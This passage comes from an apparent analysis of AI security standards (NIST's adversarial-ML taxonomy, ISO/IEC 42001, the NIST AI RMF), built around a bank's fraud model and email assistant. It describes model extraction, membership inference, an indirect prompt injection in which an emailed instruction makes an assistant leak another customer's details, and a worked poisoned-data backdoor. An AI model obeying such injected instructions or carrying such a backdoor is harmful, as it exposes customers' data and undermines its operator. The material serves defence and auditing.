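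It is also hard to say when distillation becomes theft. Anthropic describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, for example for making a smaller version of a laboratory's own model. Fortune (2026), reporting the allegations, also touches on where industry-standard practice begins. A standard that mentions model extraction should therefore make clear whether the term covers copying a model's abilities through ordinary-looking use, or only recovering its parameters.

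### Weight theft

The other form of model theft is *weight theft*, copying the files that hold a model's learned parameters. The thief gets an exact copy without querying the original, and can then use the weights for white-box evasion and some attacks on the training data. The 2026 disclosures are about queries and accounts, so they don't show how often weight theft happens.

Access control is the obvious defence here, but it has to cover more than the server that runs the model, because there may also be backups, earlier versions saved during training, and copies with a cloud provider or on customers' devices. Encrypting the stored files helps, but the system normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who controls the system then may be able to read them.

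Some attacks fall between weight theft and model extraction. Computer chips emit electromagnetic signals as they run, and researchers cited by NIST used these signals to recover simple neural networks. NIST counts this as model extraction, although the attacker relies on more than the model's answers. Rules on user accounts would do little against it, and a limit on queries might not help much either.

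### Membership inference and model inversion

Model theft harms the owner of the model. Membership inference and model inversion can harm the people whose data trained it.

In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples from their training, so a simple method is to guess "yes" if

L(f(x), y) < τ,

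where *y* is the correct answer for the record *x*, *L* measures the model's error, and τ is a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. This needs an estimate of the model's error, but other versions of the attack work when the model reveals only its final decision.

Knowing that someone was in a dataset can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. NIST's example is a study of patients with a rare disease. For the bank, an example might be a model trained only on customers who had failed to repay a loan. Anyone who could show that a customer was in the training data would also know about the unpaid loan.

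In *model inversion*, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. With a face-recognition model, the attacker can search for the image that the model most confidently matches to a given name. The result may resemble the person, but NIST notes that this method does not recover the actual photographs. Other researchers have recovered actual training samples, but one method needed access to the model's parameters, and another required the attacker to know every other training sample.

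Language models can reveal training data more directly, because they sometimes repeat passages from it word for word. Attackers have more success when they already know part of the text. NIST cites results in which some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although the models sometimes attached an address to the wrong person.

Deleting or locking the original database does not end these risks, since the model retains traces of the data in its weights. *Differential privacy*, one countermeasure, adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. It puts a mathematical bound on how well membership inference can work, but it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects only the training data. A supplier that describes its training as "privacy-preserving" may therefore have done nothing to prevent the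 model from being copied.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model acts against its operator's or user's wishes. It works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. NIST compares it to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs a user's input as a command.

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the model. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions into something the model will read later, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim.

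Suppose the bank adds a language-model assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and sends replies. A criminal sends a complaint that also contains an instruction to include another customer's details in the answer. If the assistant follows the instruction, it will look up those details using the permissions the bank gave it. The criminal has not logged in, and the bank cannot reasonably stop customers from sending emails. Giving the assistant access to fewer accounts would limit the damage, but the model could still follow instructions planted in an email.

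Such attacks can violate any of the three security properties. The example violates confidentiality. An instruction to write a false summary of a document violates integrity, and one that sends the model on a long, pointless task violates availability. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth attacker goal, *misuse*, which means getting the model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. A direct attack with this goal is called a *jailbreak*. Jailbreak tests usually involve a user who wants forbidden answers, so their results may be a poor guide to how a model handles a malicious email sent to an honest user.

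The consequences are greater when the model is an agent, because a hijacked agent may send files to the attacker or run code. In a January 2026 request for information (Federal Register, 2026), NIST said research by its technical staff had demonstrated the risk of agent hijacking. The notice also lists measures that organisations have begun to use, including restricting each agent to the permissions it needs.

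### How NIST numbers the attacks

NIST's taxonomy gives attacks identifiers, so that two documents can refer to the same attack even if they use different words. Each identifier starts with "NISTAML" (AML stands for adversarial machine learning), followed by two digits for a broad class of attack or three for a more specific attack. The broad classes are availability (.01), integrity (.02), privacy (.03), misuse (.04) and attacks through suppliers (.05).

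The March 2025 edition has separate indexes for predictive AI, such as the bank's fraud model, and for generative AI, such as a chatbot. The table shows where the seven attacks appear.

| Attack | Identifiers in the 2025 edition | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | .022; .025 for black-box evasion | Only in the predictive index |
| Data poisoning | .013; .024 if targeted; .023 for backdoors; .012 and .021 for clean-label versions | The predictive index has .013 only under availability |
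| Model extraction | .031 | Only in the predictive index, although the attack also applies to generative AI |
| Weight theft | None | NIST leaves it to ordinary cybersecurity |
| Membership inference | .033 | In both indexes |
| Model inversion | .032, "reconstruction" | Generative AI has a related entry, .038, "data extraction" |
| Prompt injection | .018 if direct; .015 if indirect | Each appears under several goals |

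If the supplier of a fraud-detection model says it has dealt with NISTAML.013, this strictly covers only poisoning that makes the whole model worse, not backdoors, which have a different identifier. "Data extraction", which targets the training data, is easy to confuse with "model extraction", which targets the model itself.

The distillation campaigns do not fit perfectly either. NIST describes model extraction mainly as an attempt to learn a model's architecture and parameters, but the laboratories Anthropic accuses wanted the model's abilities. NIST also discusses copies that only perform like the original, so there is a reasonable case for using .031. It would still be better for a contract to mention distillation explicitly.

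The taxonomy omits weight theft because its scope excludes attacks on the underlying computer platform. The attack still matters, and a company that took its entire list of threats from the taxonomy would have to add copying of the weights file from an ordinary security standard.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), the project page for its planned selections of safeguards, lists the 2025 edition of the taxonomy as a directly related publication. This listing does not make the taxonomy's voluntary guidelines binding. The guidelines also do not recommend how much risk to accept, so an organisation could label every attack correctly and still decide to do nothing about any of them.

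### The 2026 draft

The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, where NIST says that security research on them is still at an early stage. The new draft, SP 2400-102, is mostly about agents. Hamin and three of the other 2025 authors, including Vassilev, wrote it with Alie Fordyce, who also worked on the earlier edition.

According to NIST, the draft's separate index of attacks on agents will let other documents refer to those attacks precisely. Precision matters because "prompt injection" can describe both an attack that makes a chatbot give a silly answer and one that makes an agent send a customer file to a stranger, and a standard might need different safeguards for the two.

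NIST may still change the draft after the comment period ends in December. For now, a contract or audit report that uses these identifiers should cite the 2025 edition by date and label any entry from the agent index as a draft.

### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Two other vocabularies often appear beside NIST's. One is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It is useful for its cases, several of which NIST cites, including the VirusTotal incident. In another case, researchers trained a model to imitate Proofpoint's email protection system, then used what they learned to get past the original. They used extraction to achieve evasion, a connection that a company might miss if it treated the two as separate problems. NIST notes that the evasion cases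 it takes from ATLAS were demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to attacks in the wild, so an ATLAS entry is not necessarily evidence that criminals use an attack.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation concerned with software security, publishes "Top 10" lists of risks, including one for applications built on large language models and one for agentic applications. These two lists are a convenient starting point for the bank's email assistant, but less suitable for its fraud model, which is neither kind of application. Each list is limited to ten risks, so an attack that isn't listed may still be harmful.

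Companies and other organisations use these sources. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the responses to NIST's request for information on agents and found ATLAS and the OWASP lists among the frameworks cited, along with several NIST publications and ISO/IEC 42001.

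## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires about security

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO (2023) published it in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. The full text is for sale, but India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), is identical. The Estonian standards body's catalogue page for *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (EVS, 2025) also lists ISO/IEC 42001:2023 as a European standard, valid from April 2026, though that adoption alone gives it no special status under EU law.

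The standard covers the responsible development, provision and use of AI. Security is one of several concerns it addresses, along with safety, fairness, transparency and data quality. Its guidance mentions three attacks on AI systems, but the standard prescribes no specific defence or test against any of them. An organisation's level of protection depends mostly on its own risk assessment.

### From scope to management review

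If the bank wants a certificate, it first decides which activities its management system covers (clause 4.3). It could include the fraud model, which it develops itself, and leave out the network monitoring tool, which it bought. The bank has to document this scope, and top management has to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.

The bank next needs a *risk assessment* process (6.1.2) that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. For each risk, the bank assesses the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies and, where applicable, how likely the risk realistically is. It then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard does not set a list of risks that every organisation must assess. Annex C gives possible sources of risk, such as data poisoning, but it is only informative.

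In *risk treatment* (6.1.3), the bank decides what to do about the risks and which controls it needs. It must check its choice against Annex A to make sure it has not left out a necessary control, and determine whether it needs any that are not in the annex. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

The results go into the *Statement of Applicability*, the document in which an organisation lists the controls it has adopted or excluded, with reasons. An organisation may exclude a control because its risk assessment did not show a need for it. If the bank never thought of data poisoning, its Statement can therefore look complete without any protection against it. According to a note in the definition, the Statement must also reflect all the risks the organisation identified, so a reader can check whether poisoning was among them. Listing a control does not prove that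 it works, and the standard's definition of "control" includes a warning that controls may not always have the intended effect.

A separate *impact assessment* (6.1.4) covers consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. For the fraud model, this would include the effects on honest customers whose cards the bank blocks. It could easily miss theft of the model, which would mainly harm the bank. The risk assessment is the better place to consider theft, because it also covers consequences for the organisation.

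Once the system is running, the bank repeats its assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. It must carry out the treatment plan, check that the plan is effective, and revise any treatments that don't work (8.3). The bank uses *internal audits* to check whether the management system conforms to the standard and to its own rules, and whether it has implemented the system effectively. In the *management review*, top management considers the audit results, the monitoring results and any failures to meet requirements, among other things. Neither the audits nor the review has to include an attempt to attack the model.

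The word "security" appears only once in clauses 4 to 10, in a note that organisations can require a separate security impact assessment. Clause 7.5.3 requires protection against loss of confidentiality and integrity only for the management system's own documents and records.

### The 38 controls

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas, and Annex B gives guidance on each. None of the controls contains the word "security", though several affect security. The last column of the table includes points from Annex B.

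| Area | Controls | Subject | Where security comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | An AI policy, its fit with other policies, and its review | Overlap with the existing security policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way for people to report concerns | Security as a possible area of responsibility |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing resources and staff | Origin of data; staff with security expertise |
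| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on people and societies | Security and privacy as possible areas of impact |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Development, testing, deployment, operation and logs | The three named attacks; test criteria; monitoring |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation | Threats that come from relying on data; data integrity |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Instructions, reports of harm, and incidents | Telling users about incidents such as data breaches |
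| A.9 Use | 3 | Responsible and intended use | Security as a possible objective |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Shared responsibilities, suppliers and customers | Risks from bought data, models and software |

The controls in Annex A use "shall", but the annex begins by stating that organisations do not have to use all of them and may design their own. Most of the annex's controls require an organisation to define or document something and let it decide the content.

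The control on data quality (A.7.4) goes further by requiring the bank to set quality requirements and ensure that its data meets them. But the bank writes those requirements, and the guidance is mainly about suitability and bias. A poisoned record can have every field filled in correctly and still distort what the model learns.

*Provenance* means where data came from and what has happened to it since. The bank needs a process for recording it (A.7.5), but the guidance only recommends considering whether measures to verify it are necessary. A false statement of origin could therefore enter the records unchecked.

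For testing, the bank must define its verification and validation measures and the criteria for using them (A.6.2.4). The guidance suggests test methods, representative test data, acceptable error rates and conditions for release. It doesn't list any attacks to try, though a note refers to a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, which could lead a careful tester to evasion attacks.

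Control A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while the system is in use. Suggested contents include the time of each use, the data the system processed, and outputs outside the intended range. These would help the bank reconstruct an evasion attack, but they would help less against model extraction because the examples do not include the account behind each query. Anthropic's report on the distillation campaigns, for example, relied partly on patterns across accounts.

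The supplier control (A.10.3) calls for a process to ensure that whatever the bank buys fits its approach to responsible AI. The guidance covers datasets, models and software libraries as well as complete systems. It recommends matching supplier requirements and monitoring to the risk, and requiring corrective action when a component does not perform as intended. Corrective action depends on someone noticing the failure, which an attacker who plants a backdoor tries to prevent.

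### Where the standard names attacks

The guidance on operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6) contains the most specific passage on attacks. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it recommends that organisations identify information security threats specific to the AI they use and develop, such as data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. The guidance on design documentation (B.6.2.3) gives the same three examples.

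The sentence in question uses "should", so it is a recommendation, even though Annex B is labelled "normative". Normative annexes can contain recommendations as well as requirements. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation only to consider the guidance for the controls it has chosen. Under Annex B, organisations need not justify in the Statement of Applicability which parts of the guidance they followed. The bank could read the passage, decide that its existing security work is enough, and still conform.

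A bank that follows the recommendation has only identified the threats. B.6.2.6 later recommends, but does not require, checking whether existing measures can handle "these issues" and, if they cannot, considering changes or defining new measures. It is unclear which issues these are, because the two sentences come directly after an example about the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure of accuracy. They would make more sense after the list of threats and may have been misplaced during drafting.

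B.6.2.6 also comes close to describing a security test when it mentions that performance assessment can require the controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data. The bank could plant misleading payments in a copy of its training data to see whether its checks find them. But the passage is about performance in general, and it says only that assessment "can" require this.

The standard never mentions evasion, membership inference or prompt injection by name. The omission of evasion is a notable gap for the fraud model. The standard's list of definitions does not include "model stealing", so it is unclear whether the term covers weight theft as well as model extraction. The three attacks it does name are only examples, though, and an organisation that considered only those would be misreading the guidance.

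### One poisoned training set

Suppose the bank buys two million labelled payments from a data broker to add to its own. A criminal with access to the broker's files has inserted 300 false records. They show payments to one type of online shop, all for amounts ending in 37 cents, and all labelled "honest". The aim is a backdoor: the trained model should give a low fraud score to any payment that fits the pattern. (The figures are invented, and 300 records might not be enough in practice.)

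The table follows this dataset through the standard. Both banks have a documented process at each step.

| Step | A careful bank | A less careful bank that could still conform |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | Lists poisoning through bought data as a risk and plans controls | Considers the broker reputable, rates the risk as low and accepts it |
| Supplier (A.10.3) | Asks who at the broker can change records, and how the broker checks labels | Has the broker sign its responsible-AI terms |
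| Provenance (A.7.5) | Traces batches back to the card issuers and finds 300 records that no issuer recognises | Records the broker's name and the delivery date |
| Data quality (A.7.4) | Looks for unusual groups of similar records as well as errors | Checks for empty fields, duplicates and the expected share of fraud |
| Testing (A.6.2.4) | Trains the model with and without the new data, then compares scores on payments from another source | Sets aside part of the purchased data as a test set and measures the error rate |
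| Monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Breaks down confirmed fraud by shop type and amount | Watches the overall error rate |
| Internal audit (9.2) | Picks a batch and follows it back to its source | Confirms that the provenance records exist |

If the less careful bank picks its test set at random from the purchased data, the set will probably include some of the false records, still labelled "honest". When the model gives those records low fraud scores, the test counts the scores as correct, so the backdoor slightly improves the model's test result.

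The careful bank could also miss the attack. Tracing the records fails if the criminal copied the details of real payments from a real issuer. Training the model twice reveals a difference only if the comparison includes payments that fit the pattern, and the bank does not know the pattern. Its best chance is to use several different checks, so that the criminal has to get past all of them.

A good auditor might question the less careful bank's work, since the standard requires a realistic assessment of likelihood and gives poisoning as an example. But the bank has a written argument for its rating, and the standard sets no minimum check that the auditor could cite. The auditor has a stronger case after fraud losses come to light, because the bank then violates clause 8.3 if it does not review the treatment that failed.

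### Why the standard leaves the choice open

The standard's defenders can reply that a management system is supposed to work this way. The introduction describes a risk-based approach in which the level of control fits the particular use of AI. A rule strict enough to protect the bank from fraudsters would be wasteful for a restaurant that uses AI to forecast demand. Annex A is also not exhaustive, according to a note to clause 6.1.3, so organisations can add any threat or control they need.

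This flexibility also helps when attacks change. A compulsory list of defences against the three named attacks, written in 2023, would have left out prompt injection. When the bank adds an assistant that reads customers' emails, it has to reassess its risks because the change is significant, and it can add prompt injection to its assessment without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

The best argument of ISO/IEC 42001's defenders is probably that an organization must act on the risks it lists. If a bank includes data poisoning in its risk treatment plan, it must carry out the plan, verify that the treatment works and change it if it doesn't. A bank that said it screened training data for poisoning but never checked whether the screening worked would not conform. The bank chooses how to check, so the check could be weak, but it would need some evidence.

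This is a good case against compulsory defences, but a less convincing one against a compulsory list of threats to consider. The standard already requires organisations to compare their controls with Annex A in case they have missed one. A similar comparison with a list of attacks would still let them rule out an attack as irrelevant, provided they gave a reason. Without such a list, two banks with the same certificate may have assessed quite different attacks.

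Other documents are meant to fill the gap. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on threats to AI systems. In finance, FINOS's *ISO 42001*, a page in an open-source AI governance framework, attaches specific safeguards to ISO/IEC 42001's controls. Under operation and monitoring, for example, it lists "model version pinning", which means keeping a fixed version of a model instead of automatically accepting a supplier's updates. A company can use such safeguards in its management system, but it can be certified without them.

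### Combining it with ISO/IEC 27001

Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that organisations also use ISO/IEC 27001, the corresponding management system standard for information security, if they want to deal with security as thoroughly and systematically as ISO/IEC 42001 deals with AI. The annex advises managing security for the whole system, because an AI system also contains ordinary software and hardware.

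ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 are easy to combine. In *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, the audit firm Sensiba notes that the standards have similar structures and that auditors evaluate overlapping information. It suggests that a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can be well on its way to ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The bank could use the same processes for internal audits, document control and management review under both standards, but it would still need to add AI-specific questions to its risk assessment.

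A cross-reference in Annex D may mislead readers looking for advice on protecting a model. For controls that partly relate to information security, it points to B.6.1.2, where the only passage about security describes using AI to predict, detect and prevent attacks. Advice on protecting a model is in B.6.2.3, B.6.2.6 and the guidance on data.

ISO/IEC 27001 would mainly help the bank protect the places where data and models are stored. Advisera, which sells support for ISO certification, links the standard with information management, access control and encryption. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers where the data came from, whether it is suitable and how the model behaves in use. Those points matter for the broker's false records, which arrived through an authorised purchase.

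The combination helps least against attacks through permitted inputs and outputs, such as evasion and model extraction. The bank can add both threats to either risk assessment and must then treat them, but neither certificate shows how often the model withstood an attack. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) justifies a separate code by the differences between AI and other software, such as the risks of data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

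### What a certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that a certification body audited an organisation's AI management system, within a stated scope, and found that it conformed. The rules for certification bodies are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, sets out provisions of both in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

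According to the checklist, the certificate must give the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The bank would be misusing its certificate if it advertised an "ISO 42001-certified fraud model".

ISO/IEC 42006 gives auditors three objectives: to determine whether the management system is effective, to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment, and to determine whether the system has achieved its objectives. The second gives an auditor a reason to ask about poisoning, but none of the three requires the auditor to test the model by attacking it. The certifier may also compare controls beyond those in Annex A, so a client that wants its security examined more closely could ask for this.

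NABCB also requires the client to report, before the audit, any confidential material that auditors cannot see, which may include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. If it can, the bank may receive a certificate even though no auditor has looked at its training data.

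The normal certification cycle lasts three years, with a two-stage audit at the start, surveillance audits in the first and second years, and recertification in the third. A fraud model that a bank retrains every month could change about a dozen times between visits. Auditors can check how the bank controls those changes, but they cannot vouch for each version.

Auditors must have worked in IT or data protection for at least four years and have at least a year's experience with AI. They also need previous auditing experience and at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems. The selection criteria don't include experience in attacking or defending models. The audit team must collectively have knowledge of information and data security, but only "if applicable". A certifier could reasonably read this as applying to nearly every AI system, but the wording also allows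 a team with little knowledge of security.

Team leaders normally need experience from audits under an AI auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, taking part in at least three ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. This may help security, since those leaders will know how to audit access rights and incident handling, but they may have less experience with training data.

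To stay independent, certifiers also may not advise the companies they certify on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Nor may they carry out those companies' internal audits or outsource certification audits. An auditor who notices that the bank does not check the data it buys can identify this as an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution.

Accreditation of certifiers is still fairly new in this field. BSI, the British standards and certification organisation, was the first body accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS, the British accreditation body. BSI announced this on 25 November 2025, almost two years after the standard came out, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, had also accredited BSI.

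The announcement reproduced in *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* mentions concerns about a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers of AI audits. BSI competes with those providers, so it has an interest in the warning. *ISO 42001 explained*, from the certifier DQS, is more restrained and describes accreditation arrangements as still being developed. Certificates issued before July 2025 predate ISO/IEC 42006, so the auditors involved may not have met its requirements on AI experience.

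## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks about security

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose which threats to assess and how to test for them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), an American document with a similar purpose, leaves even more to the organisation's choice. NIST wrote it at the direction of a 2020 act of Congress, for organisations of any size that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It is voluntary guidance, and there is no certificate for following it.

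The framework's core is a list of 72 outcomes for an organisation to achieve, covering fairness, privacy, environmental impact and many other topics. Only one, Measure 2.7, contains the word "security".

### The four functions

NIST groups the outcomes under four functions. For the bank's fraud model, they would mean roughly this:

- *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and culture. The bank's executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the bank keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans for failures in bought data or software.
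- *Map* covers the system's purpose and what could go wrong. The bank describes the model and its components, including any data from a broker, and estimates how likely and how large each impact is. It also documents how much risk it will tolerate.
- *Measure* covers testing and monitoring. The bank tests the model before deployment and regularly afterwards, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure.
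- *Manage* covers what the bank does about the results. It decides whether to go ahead with the model, and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. It also needs a way to switch the model off.

Organisations may choose which of the Framework's outcomes to pursue, and NIST states that the actions under the functions are not a checklist. A supplier can therefore say that it uses the Framework without having done anything about Measure 2.7. A customer who cares about security should ask to see the security evaluation.

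### What "secure and resilient" means

The NIST Framework lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and explains it in two paragraphs. A system is *resilient* if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or can degrade safely when necessary. It is *secure* if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Security includes resilience, but also covers ways to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks.

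The passage gives three common security concerns as examples: adversarial examples (crafted inputs that attackers use for evasion), data poisoning, and the "exfiltration" of models, training data or other intellectual property through the system's endpoints, where users and other programs connect to it. The last description fits model extraction well, but it fits weight theft less well because a thief can copy the weights from a backup without using an endpoint. Prompt injection is not among the examples.

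Attacks that reveal training data also come up under a different characteristic, "privacy-enhanced", where NIST notes that AI can allow inferences that identify people or disclose private information about them. The matching outcome is Measure 2.10, on privacy risk. If a bank gave Measure 2.7 to its security team and Measure 2.10 to its lawyers, neither group might test the model for membership inference.

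The definition of "secure" also has a weakness, because mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access may not stop evasion. NIST partly addresses this in the next paragraph, which extends resilience to adversarial use of the model or data. A bank that read only the first paragraph might conclude that access control was enough.

### What Measure 2.7 leaves to the user

Under Measure 2.7, the system's security and resilience, as identified in the Map function, "are evaluated and documented". Measure 2.6, which covers safety, is more demanding because the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. Measure 2.7 has no such condition, so if the bank found that most evasion attempts succeeded and documented this, it would have achieved the outcome, although it would still have to deal with the result under the Manage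 function.

Because of the reference to Map, an attack that the bank overlooked when it identified its risks can go untested, as under ISO/IEC 42001. Two other outcomes offer some protection. Under Measure 3.1, the bank regularly looks for unanticipated risks, and under Manage 2.3, it follows procedures when a previously unknown risk turns up.

According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, standards for AI security have to address which components to secure, which threats they face, and what counts as adequate protection for each. Measure 2.7 leaves all three decisions to the user. The table shows the decisions the bank would have to make, with invented answers.

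| Decision | What the Framework offers | A possible answer for the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacks? | Three examples, plus whatever the organisation found under Map | Evasion with stolen cards; poisoning through recent payments |
| Which tests? | Advice to document the methods and to measure under conditions similar to real use | Testers vary the amount, shop and time of a payment, with up to 20 tries each |
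| Who tests? | Internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both | An outside team |
| What result is acceptable? | The organisation's own risk tolerance | No more than 5% of the payments get through |
| How often? | "Regularly" | After each monthly retraining |

The bank could express the result as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose the testers start with 400 fraudulent payments that the model blocks, and get 60 of them through by changing the details. Counting each payment once, however many tries it took, the rate is

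60 / 400 = 15%,

which is three times the bank's limit. Now suppose the bank had only added random errors to the same payments, and 4 had got through. The rate would be 1%, comfortably within the limit. Both tests are evaluations that the bank could document under Measure 2.7, but only the first resembles what a criminal would do. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the attack.

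NIST leaves the limit open and does not prescribe a risk tolerance, because acceptable risk depends on the use, the law and the organisation. It wants people to use judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that people can oversimplify or game existing measures.

Other standards are similar in this respect. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) cites an earlier review by the same researchers, which concluded that security standards generally encourage the use of metrics without proposing a specific set. This is convenient for the organisation doing the evaluation, but its customers may receive results from two suppliers and have no way to compare them.

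The Framework's firmest guidance is that when an AI system poses unacceptable risk, such as when severe harm is already happening, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. But in most cases the organisation itself decides how much risk is unacceptable.

### Where NIST sends readers for security

NIST does not present the Framework as a complete guide to security. The passage on "secure and resilient" refers readers to two other NIST documents, the Cybersecurity Framework and the Risk Management Framework. Despite its similar name, the Risk Management Framework is a separate process for managing security risk in information systems. A supplier that claims to follow "the NIST RMF" could mean either one, so it is worth asking which.

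NIST also advises organisations to treat AI risks together with other critical risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy. It notes that AI systems share many security problems with other software, including those in the underlying hardware and code. The security passage is therefore short partly by design.

NIST also maintains a Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each outcome. The website myctrl.tools has what appears to be a copy of the Playbook's entry on Measure 2.7, whose reading list includes MITRE's ATLAS and the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's taxonomy of attacks can also help. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* connects it with mapping, measuring and managing AI security risks.

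A bank can say that it uses the AI Risk Management Framework without following these references. If it does follow them, it could take its list of attacks from the taxonomy and its ordinary safeguards from the cybersecurity documents. It would still need to work out which safeguards help against which attacks, though NIST's Cyber AI Profile and control overlays may eventually help with that.

### The Generative AI Profile, and which version is current

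NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) adapts the Framework to systems that produce text, images or other content. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned online summary, dates the profile to July 2024 and describes it as extending coverage to prompt injection and data poisoning.

If so, the Profile fills an important gap for the bank's email assistant, but it is less relevant to the fraud model, which is not generative. A contract that relies on the Profile should quote NIST's wording rather than a summary.

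A major revision of the Framework would change its version number from 1.0 to 2.0, and a minor one would change it to 1.1. NIST expects to formally review the Framework, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. Version 1.0 was still in use on 27 March 2026, when Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matched its outcomes to a catalogue of controls.

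That is weak evidence about the months since. The September 2026 order on "super intelligence" could also result in a new title for the Framework, or even a new number, as happened with the taxonomy. Anyone citing it should therefore give the number (AI 100-1), version and date, and check NIST's website for a successor.

### An audit that found 136 concerns

Some organisations nevertheless treat the Framework as a security guide. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) examines how well it would protect them. The study ran from May 2023 to May 2024 and covered the NIST Framework, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office.

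Five researchers read the documents line by line, looking for "security concerns". A concern was any recommendation or policy that could compromise security if an organisation implemented it as written. The researchers worked independently at first, then compared their findings and dropped those on which they could not agree. They ended up with 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST document, 30 in the British toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. (One table in the paper has the NIST and ALTAI totals the other way round, but the text and the later calculations use 78 for NIST.)

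The researchers attributed each concern about the NIST framework to one of four root causes: under-defined processes (32 concerns), ambiguous specifications (20), data vulnerabilities (16) and controls that could not be enforced as written (10). For example, they objected to the undefined term "acceptable limits" and to unclear procedures for retiring components from other companies.

Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mostly those with higher risk ratings. They classified each one as confirmed, plausible or rejected, and a finding needed the support of at least three of them. They did not review the full list because the team wanted to limit their time away from work.

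### The risk score and the gap percentage

Madhavan and colleagues give each concern a risk score:

risk score = probability × impact.

Probability runs from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), and impact from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), so the score can range from 1 to 20. The average for the NIST document is 10.54.

The researchers criticise the phrase "Ensure system resilience" because it comes without a benchmark. In an invented example, one reviewer considers a resulting security failure likely (4) and its impact critical (3), for a score of 12, which the paper's risk matrix rates as high. A second reviewer considers the failure occasional (3) and its impact moderate (2), for a score of 6 and a rating of medium. A difference of one step on each scale halves the score, and the phrase gives the reviewers no basis for settling their disagreement.

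The *compliance-security gap percentage* uses these ratings:

gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns) × 100.

For NIST, the paper reports 19 extremely high and 30 high concerns out of 78, which gives

(19 + 30) / 78 × 100 = 62.8%.

The published figure is 69.23%, which would require 54 such concerns instead of 49. The discussion section of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a third figure, 56.41%, which corresponds to 44. The figures for the other two documents do not match their counts either:

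| Document | High or extremely high | All concerns | Gap from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 49 | 78 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 17 | 28 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| UK toolkit | 19 | 30 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

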